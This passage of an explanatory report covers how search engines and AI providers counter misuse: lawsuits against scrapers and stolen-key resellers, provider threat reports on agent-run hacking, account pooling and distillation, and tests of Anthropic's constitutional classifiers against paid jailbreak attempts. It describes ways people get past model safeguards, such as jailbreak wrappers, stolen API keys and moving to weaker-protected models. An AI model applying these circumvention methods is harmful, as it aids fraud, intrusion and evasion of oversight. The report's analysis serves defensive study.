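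The ruling changed Google's conduct, but people can still reach the same page in other ways. They can search for the subject instead of the name, and in 2019 the same court decided that Google need not delist results worldwide. These gaps matter less than they do for piracy. The harm to Costeja González was that anyone who casually looked up his name would see his old debts. Few such people would try a second search, whereas someone who wants a free film will often keep looking.

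### An EU limit on spam enforcement

Law can also restrict a defense, as it did with Google's rule against site reputation abuse. When Google began enforcing the rule in Germany in January 2025, search results changed within days. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports that a search for coupon codes, which had returned many news websites, no longer showed any third-party content in its top results. Publishers lost income from this, and Stanciuc explains that they regard sponsored sections and affiliate reviews as ordinary business.

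The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to treat business users fairly and without discrimination. In November 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the act, opened an inquiry into whether Google's anti-spam policy violated that duty. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise" their websites, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google replied in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

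Google still gave way, and the possible penalty helps explain why. A breach of the DMA can cost a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2026 the Commission also fined Google €890 million for breaches of the same law (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy. But Google kept part of it. Manual demotions no longer affect what searchers see in the EU and three associated countries, but according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), its systems may separate the affected section from the rest of the site and over time rank it independently. A newspaper's coupon section would then stop benefiting from the newspaper's reputation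 but receive no further penalty. Site owners can also ask Google to reconsider, and some can take the dispute to mediation.

Nobody has yet measured whether spam has increased in Europe as a result. The change makes a good test possible because, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe*, it is the first time the outcome of a Google spam policy has depended on the searcher's location. A crawler could run the same English searches every day from Dublin, inside the EU, and London, outside it, and compare how much third-party content appears.

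### Why the search itself is rarely a crime

Dork queries alone rarely lead to charges. Anyone can search Google, and computer crime laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punish entering a computer without permission. The offense usually begins when the searcher breaks into a machine found through the query.

The best-known example is the intrusion at the Bowman Avenue Dam, a small flood-control dam in Rye Brook, New York. In March 2016 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of seven Iranians, mostly for attacks that had overwhelmed the websites of American banks. Prosecutors also charged one of the men, Hamid Firoozi, with repeatedly entering the dam's control system in August and September 2013. He could see water levels and temperatures, and he could have operated the sluice gate if workers had not disconnected it for maintenance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that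 he had found the system through a dork query. A trial was unlikely because the defendants were in Iran.

Olivier Laurelli, a French blogger known as Bluetouff, came closer to being punished for a search. In 2012 a Google search led him to internal documents that ANSES, the French food safety agency, had left open by mistake, and he downloaded about 8,000 files. A trial court acquitted him. In February 2014 an appeal court agreed that he had not entered the system illegally, since the agency had failed to protect it. But it fined him €3,000 for copying the files and for staying in the system after he noticed a login page on the site. France's highest court upheld the decision in 2015.

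Prosecutors can therefore charge a person who uses what a dork finds, but they have little reason to look for people who only search. SearchAudit found malicious queries from more than 40,000 internet addresses in three months of Bing logs, and a few cases a year could not have reduced that number much. No study has examined whether the publicity deterred anyone.

The FBI's crackdown on fake antivirus software did more against abusers than brand owners' domain seizures did. The GR botnet's operator lost his best customer as a result of the crackdown.

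### Lawsuits against scrapers

Companies that sell search results are easier to find than people who use dorks because they advertise, have customers and sometimes have a US office. Many of their customers are legitimate businesses that want to know where their websites rank, so lawsuits against these companies also affect a trade that does no obvious harm to the public.

DeLaine Prado, Google's general counsel, called the suit against SerpApi a last resort after technical measures had failed. Google sued under Section 1201 of the DMCA, which is separate from the part that governs delisting. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical barrier that controls access to copyrighted work, or providing others with a tool to do so. Google's barrier is SearchGuard, the system behind the JavaScript requirement of January 2025. It sends the browser a small program to run, which an ordinary browser does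 without the user noticing. Google accuses SerpApi of solving this challenge once and passing the authorization to other browsers that never solved it.

Possible damages ranged from $200 to $2,500 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results* reports Google's estimate that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of automated searches a day. If each search counted as a violation, even 100 million a day would come to at least $20 billion a day, while SerpApi reportedly earns a few million dollars a year. Google could never have collected that much, so an order to stop the scraping would have been worth more to it.

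Reddit, the discussion site, had sued two months earlier in New York. Its complaint, Reddit (2025), named SerpApi, a Lithuanian scraping company called Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which it described as a former Russian botnet. It also sued Perplexity, an AI company that answers questions using web pages, for allegedly obtaining Reddit posts from Google's results through SerpApi. In the summer of 2026, two federal judges considered the same barrier and reached different results:

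| Question | Google's suit, California | Reddit's suit, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted work? | Not when the results contain none; perhaps when they include licensed images | Plausibly, since excerpts of posts can be protected |
| Did the copyright owners authorize it? | Google gave no details of its licenses | Plausibly, under Reddit's agreements with its users and Google |
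| Can a company sue without owning the copyright? | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Both claims dismissed, with permission to revise one part | Three of six claims go ahead, including two of the three under the DMCA |

The New York judge also rejected the argument that SearchGuard could not control access because people can read the same results freely. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens for a home's residents but not for visitors. Much of the difference between the two outcomes came from what each company had told the court about its licenses. The judges decided only whether the complaints alleged enough for the cases to continue, not whether the scraping was illegal.

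Google tried to fill the gap with an amended complaint on August 10 that focused on permission from copyright owners, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026). The judge dismissed that version too in November, and according to Schwartz, the case would end for good if Google did not amend it again by the end of the month.

Google's technical changes affected scrapers more than its legal action did. Search Engine Land's *Google change disrupts SEO tools, resulting in data blackouts* describes how several rank-tracking tools stopped reporting data after a change Google made in January 2025. That September, Google stopped returning 100 results at once, and the software company Semrush reported that collecting a full set of results cost ten times as much. Another supplier, DataForSEO, found a workaround that cut the cost by 80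 percent, but Google blocked it within five days.

These measures made scraping more expensive but did not end it. Google says that SerpApi quickly got around SearchGuard, and that SerpApi's search volume grew by as much as 25,000 percent in the two years before Google sued. SearchGuard was running for almost half of that time.

Reddit's claim against Perplexity may matter more than either company's claims against SerpApi. The New York judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself broken the law by running the searches. If a scraper's customers can be liable, an AI company may prefer to pay for a license, while a small scraper that loses in court can reappear under another name. The judge accepted a similar argument about Reddit's losses, that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to buy a license.

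### Stolen access to Microsoft's AI service

Microsoft had a simpler legal case than Google because the defendants had used stolen credentials. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using access keys stolen from paying customers, and software built to get past Microsoft's safeguards, to reach its AI image service and resell that access. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

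In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. Users of the service had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft reported that the seizure disrupted the group and that its members began to blame one another in online chats. Some also posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. This is good evidence that the suit made it harder for the group to operate, but it doesn't show whether the total amount of abuse fell. Microsoft published no count of abusive images before and after the seizure, and buyers could turn to another reseller or to an open-weight image model.

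Customer accounts helped Microsoft in court as well as in its investigation. Anyone can open a Google results page, so Google had to argue about who owned the pictures on it. Microsoft's case involved stolen keys that belonged to identifiable customers, and using a stolen key is a much more familiar offense.

### Harmful outputs and the nudification ban

An AI model can produce the illegal material itself, so a user may commit a crime without breaking into anything. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making sexual images of children using Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers. No provider was monitoring his prompts, and investigators found him through a report from Instagram, where he had allegedly sent such images to a teenager. In 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home but let the charges of making and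 distributing them proceed. Abuse of open-weight models may often be undetectable until someone shares the output.

AI providers face more legal risk for a model's output than search engines face for their results. US law generally protects a search engine from liability for pages that other people wrote, but that protection probably does not cover text or images from a company's own model. Lawsuits can also change a provider's conduct. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 after her son's suicide, and a federal judge let most of her case proceed in May 2025. That November the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with her and several other families. The suit was probably not the only cause of the restriction, because the company also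 faced public criticism and new state laws.

Regulators acted faster over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users were using it to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in underwear or less. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations of X. Within days of Ofcom's announcement, X said that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and that it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still sometimes get sexualized pictures of one another.

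The EU then banned "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person appear naked, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" (December 2026). Companies that violate one of the Act's outright bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

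The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Earlier action against such apps suggests that small operators may leave a market without closing down. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. In 2025 his office reported that ten sites had gone offline or could no longer be reached from California. Those blocked only in California remain available elsewhere.

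Large companies with business in the EU have much more to lose than anonymous websites do, so the ban should affect general-purpose chatbots and app stores first. That could still reduce harm, because a tool inside a popular social network reaches people who would never have looked for a nudification site. The ban will do little to stop someone who already has an open-weight model on their own computer.

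Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. As with copyright notices, the victim has to find the image first, and removing one copy does not prevent someone from posting another.

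## What providers and underground markets show about misuse of models

A company that hosts a model can examine the prompts users send, while a court sees an abuser only after someone has identified one. Since early 2024 the large providers have published threat reports, which describe misuse they found on their own services and how they responded. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators work. They get leads from detection software, the staff who enforce the company's rules, partners, and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who it was, then ban the accounts and adjust the safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about misuse of hosted models comes from such reports, and the companies choose which cases to include.

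### Early experiments

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups with links to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models to translate documents, look things up and correct code. Microsoft wrote that it had not yet seen any particularly novel attack as a result. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, which tracks hackers, recalled that until January 2025 attackers had also used Google's model Gemini mostly to save time.

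Ordinary criminals were also slow to take up AI. In late 2023 the security company Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two criminal forums, compared with roughly 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period.

Simple uses are still the most common. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers, like everyone else, mainly use models for research and troubleshooting. In its example of getting around a safeguard, the user claims to be a security expert checking a router for flaws. Many people who type that are telling the truth, so the provider, like a search engine that receives a dork query, has difficulty telling attackers from legitimate users.

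### Attacks carried out by agents

Search worms automated the search for targets. An AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, can also automate much of the break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents did the work or directed it, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

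In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack political parties, news organizations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. A separate group, probably based in Changsha, China, and including two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organizations and had agents look for unknown flaws in security products while the operators were away. Anthropic concludes that the skill shown in an attack no longer indicates who is behind it.

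Anthropic analyzed a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware and other attack tools. Anthropic also saw attackers using AI in the later and more difficult stages of a break-in. It left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail for a thorough assessment. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and gave up would leave little detail, so the sample probably overrepresents persistent attackers.

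### The trade in access to models

The first thorough study of criminal services built on models was *Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums in 2023 and identified 212 services that offered to write malware, phishing e-mails and scam websites. Most sellers ran a wrapper service, which puts a new name and interface on somebody else's model. Some used open-weight models that would answer anything, and others sent customers' requests to a commercial model with instructions designed to get past its safeguards. One service, WormGPT, earned about $28,000 in two months.

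Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that the underground market for illicit AI tools had matured during 2025. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), researchers searched 16,106 listings from three forums for the names of uncensored models, which are open-weight models without the usual refusals. They found skilled users teaching others to run these models themselves instead of paying for a criminal service.

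Much of the trade is now in access to ordinary commercial models. A customer's software connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer so the provider can bill them. Anthropic points out that someone who steals a key can sell computing power billed to the customer, and can also avoid detection because the activity appears to be the customer's. Most stolen keys come from customers who exposed them by mistake, for example in public code. Johnny Long's first dork queries looked for information exposed by the same kind of carelessness.

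Brokers buy the keys and supply resellers, who switch to another key when one stops working. Techzine described one large operation that sold stolen access at 40 to 60 percent below the retail price. Some hackers use the stolen keys themselves. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, ran attacks with one victim's key for about three weeks. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month.

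The market also gets accounts from free trials. Google saw one group try to use software that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them, and saw another group pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling hides who sent which prompt and spreads the cost. Search engines had the opposite problem when thousands of innocent people shared one internet address.

Not everyone who buys resold access is a criminal. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so people there who want it for ordinary work need a reseller. One account that Anthropic examined served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to write a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

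Some sellers also cheat their buyers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed the prompts to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Mass extraction of answers

The largest counts in the threat reports concern distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. After accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, Anthropic reported new campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three. It gave totals for five of them:

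| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

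These add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in the February disclosure. This does not show that extraction grew twelvefold, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at recognizing the campaigns, but extraction did continue despite public accusations and bans.

The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. A model trained on full reasoning learns more than one trained on answers alone, which is why Anthropic shows users only a summary. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The customers' data therefore went to an American company without their knowledge. One customer, which Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person. SenseTime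 bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company.

OpenAI reported a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026), which traces the earliest activity to the first week of July. The campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Anthropic's similar accusation lends OpenAI's claim some support, although both companies compete with Moonshot.

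In February 2026, Google described frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world, and by September it had seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts, according to Techzine.

### Bans and the accounts that replace them

All four companies respond to misuse mainly by closing accounts, and their reports contain several examples of abusers coming back:

| Provider | What it counted | What it did | Signs of a return |
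|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 40 networks of abusers from 2024 to late 2025; over 15,000 accounts in one extraction campaign | Banned accounts; blocked new registrations by one scam network | A likely Russian influence operation resumed after an earlier ban |
| Anthropic | 832 accounts banned for hacking; about 190 million exchanges by five companies | Banned accounts; blocked requests; demanded identity checks | Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts |
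| Google | Extraction campaigns, some above 100 million prompts | Disabled accounts | Groups used tools that replace lost accounts |
| Microsoft | Accounts of five state-linked groups in 2024 | Closed accounts; sued sellers of stolen access | Not reported |

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* gives the figure of 40 networks. The Russian operation appears again in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The scam network was based in Poipet, Cambodia, and used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and impersonating the police. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI made it harder for the network to start again by blocking new registrations as well as banning its accounts.

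Alibaba's campaign shows how little a simple ban can achieve. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against them together instead of one by one.

The cases in threat reports cannot show how long a typical abuser lasts before a ban. Some bans come quickly, many must go unreported, and a report is more likely to feature someone who did a great deal before the ban. Bing closed the median fraudulent advertiser's account in less than a day, but that figure came from its complete internal records.

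### What rate limits and identity checks can do

At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Someone whose coding agent works all day may send as many. Xiaomi averaged about 13 a day per account, and Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. A rate limit low enough to catch an account that sends six requests a day would also block ordinary users. A few accounts may have been much busier than these averages, but the pattern resembles the change in Bing's logs between 2009 and 2010, when attackers spread fewer searches over more addresses.

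Rate limits still affect the price of abuse. Suppose an abuser wants *N* exchanges a day, each account can send *c* a day, an account costs *p* and it lasts *L* days before a ban. Then

daily cost = (*N*/*c*) × (*p*/*L*)

A stricter rate limit lowers *c*, an identity check raises *p*, and faster detection lowers *L*. In an invented example, an account costs $20 and lasts ten days. At Alibaba's peak rate, 3,500 accounts would cost $7,000 a day, or about a quarter of a cent per exchange. If identity checks doubled the price and faster bans halved the life of an account, the cost would rise to $28,000 a day, still less than one cent per exchange. A large company could easily pay that, but a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message could not.

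Techzine reports that Google found the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. Better defenses could have caused this by making accounts scarcer, but so could rising demand, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many accounts were sold. The formula does not apply to stolen keys, because the thief's access lasts until the owner or the provider notices.

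Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers therefore don't have to prove their identity. But one group in Anthropic's report had a system for producing verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, so some criminals already know how to pass identity checks elsewhere.

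### Holding back the strongest abilities

A provider can also restrict what an account may do. Anthropic's strongest models in 2026 are Fable, which is available to the public with strict safeguards against hacking, and Mythos, which is not. Apart from one extraction case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved weaker models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 came out during the period the report covers, so abusers had less time to use it.

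The behavior of one company, Zhipu, is better evidence. Its researchers tried to get training data on hacking from Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. The researchers eventually switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. So the safeguards protected Fable, but the abuse moved to the next best models.

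A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic counted more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed, although the attacker did steal production keys from one AI company.

Biology is harder, because the same request can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and they blocked such material in two of its five published biology cases. In two others, researchers used Claude to design new toxins, largely for medical purposes such as painkillers, and the classifiers let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic banned both users in May 2026, but because they were in a country it does not serve. When it reviewed 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers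 hostile, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biology abilities only to users it has checked. Such trusted access programs let a provider consider who is asking as well as what they ask, which a search engine with anonymous users could hardly do. They will also exclude some honest scientists, and the report does not estimate how many.

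### Several providers at once

Moving to another provider is easy for an abuser who already uses several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that abusers seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. The returning Russian operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps divided its work the same way. Claude wrote the messages of 4,700 invented people, a second model suggested replies to human workers, and a third made the profile pictures. Anthropic found the studio and shared its findings with the other companies. The conversations looked like ordinary role-play. A classifier that reads one prompt and one answer at a time could not have detected the fraud, because no single exchange revealed that the app had told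 its users that everyone on it was human.

Attackers also plan for losing access. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the screen to Gemini and gets back instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, but its makers had designed it to accept a new API key remotely, much as the operators of search worms in 2005 could replace a blocked query through a chat channel. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. Anthropic warns that a capable attacker might in theory adapt this way faster than defenders can write new detection rules. In Santy's time, new variants appeared over many months.

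### Models that no provider can watch

Some abusers have started running models where providers can't monitor them. SiliconANGLE's account of Google's September 2026 findings describes UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China that attacks research institutions. Google suspects the group of running open-weight models on hacked cloud servers, which would hide its prompts from model providers and leave someone else to pay for the computing.

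Google found another sign of unseen use in a criminal group's code. In May 2026 it reported the first case in which it believed attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once, and Google may have stopped them by alerting the maker. Google inferred that AI was involved from the code's textbook formatting, long explanations and invented severity score. It doubts that the model was Gemini. If it is right, the attackers used another company's model or an open-weight one, and Google had only the finished program as evidence.

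Nobody knows how much misuse happens on open-weight models. The rising price of commercial accounts suggests that many buyers still find the hosted models better or more convenient. If a free model on their own machine worked as well, they would have little reason to pay for accounts that may soon stop working. However, some of those buyers are ordinary users in countries where the service is unavailable, and others are companies that want the answers as training data, so hackers may be leaving the market even as it grows.

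### How much criminals gain

Some of the evidence in threat reports is less alarming than their headlines. Google titled a summary of its latest findings *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (November 2026), and the full report describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of agents. The case that AI gives attackers a large gain is strongest for hacking, but even there Anthropic notes that groups who steal and resell data worked in much the same way before AI. Anthropic tries to measure this gain, or uplift, by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Its figure is the investigators' estimate, because nobody can observe the same attackers working without a model.

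AI appears to have helped influence operations only slightly. Google wrote in May 2026 that AI had not given any of them a breakthrough, and that it had not found the material they made with Gemini in circulation. In September, Google still had not seen a successful live campaign run by AI bots, according to Mitchell. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that most posts in one Russian campaign drew few views, although some of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

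Another Russian campaign, in Latin America, set up a fake research center and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was the recruits' own research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as forging leaked documents. Influence campaigns have always had trouble finding an audience, and using a model to write more posts does not solve that problem.

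Fraud is somewhere in between. The dating studio used invented profiles to exchange about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks, which would have been very expensive with human writers. But the studio still hired real people for video calls, because users of a dating app want to see a face and the operators did not trust a model to provide one. It hired about one person for every three invented profiles, which is more than 1,500 workers if each had one profile.

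Models also help potential victims. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps with. This is one of the few ratios that a provider has published, but it doesn't measure whether people lose more or less money overall, because one successful fraud may cost a victim more than many warnings save.

### Comparing threat reports with search logs

Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Google's November summary promotes its own security product, and Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals of the companies they accuse of extraction. The reports give many counts of abusive accounts and exchanges but almost never the total number of accounts or exchanges. Without those totals, a reader cannot tell whether 832 banned accounts are a large or a tiny share, or whether a rise reflects more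 abuse or better detection.

The search logs were no more open to outsiders, who had to rely on a few papers by people with access. But those papers were easier to check, because the researchers described how much data they searched and how they found the abuse, and some estimated how much they missed.

Unlike those papers, threat reports name particular attackers and list the web addresses and servers they used, so other companies can look for the same traces. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described attacks through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic later recognized in the work of the Russian espionage group. The security company ESET had found PromptSpy before Google examined it. Such overlaps make it unlikely that the companies invent or badly misread their main cases, but they do not show how common such cases are.

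Criminal forums provide a partial outside check on what providers report. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects forum posts in a database called CrimeBB, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses it to study whether AI tools help people learn criminal skills and how they affect the economics of crime. Its search terms include "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding", which means having a model write software from plain instructions. The posts come from a wider range of people than the cases a provider selects, but sellers exaggerate, and a state espionage group or a company that extracts answers from a model has no reason to post.

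Google evaluated its warnings about child sexual abuse material by comparing places that got them with places that did not. No AI provider appears to have evaluated its bans or identity checks this way. A provider that introduced identity checks in some countries before others could count suspicious accounts in both groups and publish the difference without revealing how it detects those accounts. It would also need figures from its competitors to learn how much of the abuse had moved to their services.

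## Controlled tests of model safeguards, and of models against web search

Threat reports cannot show what share of abuse a safeguard stops. In a controlled test, researchers write or commission the abusive requests themselves, so they can count how many get through. They can also measure uplift by having one group do a dangerous task with a model and another with only the web.

### How a classifier judges prompts and answers

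SearchAudit's patterns matched the wording of malicious searches. A classifier on a model service is often a language model itself, and its developer trains it to recognize what a text is about, however someone phrases it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic builds one:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. An example for chemistry permits explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
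2. A model without safeguards writes example prompts and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Software translates and rephrases the examples, so that the classifier learns the subject and not just the wording.
4. Anthropic trains the classifier on the examples. The classifier then gives each new text a score, and the service blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

One classifier scores the prompt before the model answers. A second scores the answer as the model writes it, after each word or part of a word, so the service can stop the answer before it is finished. This second classifier can judge text that nobody has written before, whereas the 2006 proposal by Google's researchers to judge searches by their results relied on pages already marked as vulnerable.

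The developer still has to choose the threshold. A lower one catches more abuse and blocks more legitimate users.

### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give answers its developer has forbidden. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

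Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a protected prototype and offered up to $15,000 for one. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although the testers did extract some harmful information.

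The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for a public service, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and tested it against automated attacks. The protected model refused more than 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the same model without the classifiers. On real traffic, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of requests refused and used 23.7 percent more computing power. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate on real traffic.

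The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), made two main changes. Its classifier scores an answer together with the prompt, because whether a reply is dangerous can depend on the question. The system also checks every exchange with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes. The probe adds almost no compute, and only the exchanges it flags go to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final system, the probe flags about 5.5 percent of traffic.

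Human testers attacked each version with eight forbidden questions. The table lists a bypass as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of them.

| Version | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Testers' attempts | Serious bypasses | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer scored together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
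| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and no bypass got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in security. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious bypasses on average, so finding one is consistent with no improvement. Paid testers can also miss jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

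The fall in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025. But their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, so the new design apparently accounts for a small part of the difference.

### Why most alarms can be false

Abuse is rare, so even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 prompt in 10,000 is abusive, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of abusive prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. In a million prompts:

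- 100 are abusive, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are legitimate, and the classifier flags about 1,000 of them.

The classifier is right in 95 of about 1,095 cases, or 9 percent of the times it fires. If *b* is the share of prompts that are abusive, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

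In this example, catching every abusive prompt would raise the result only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16 percent.

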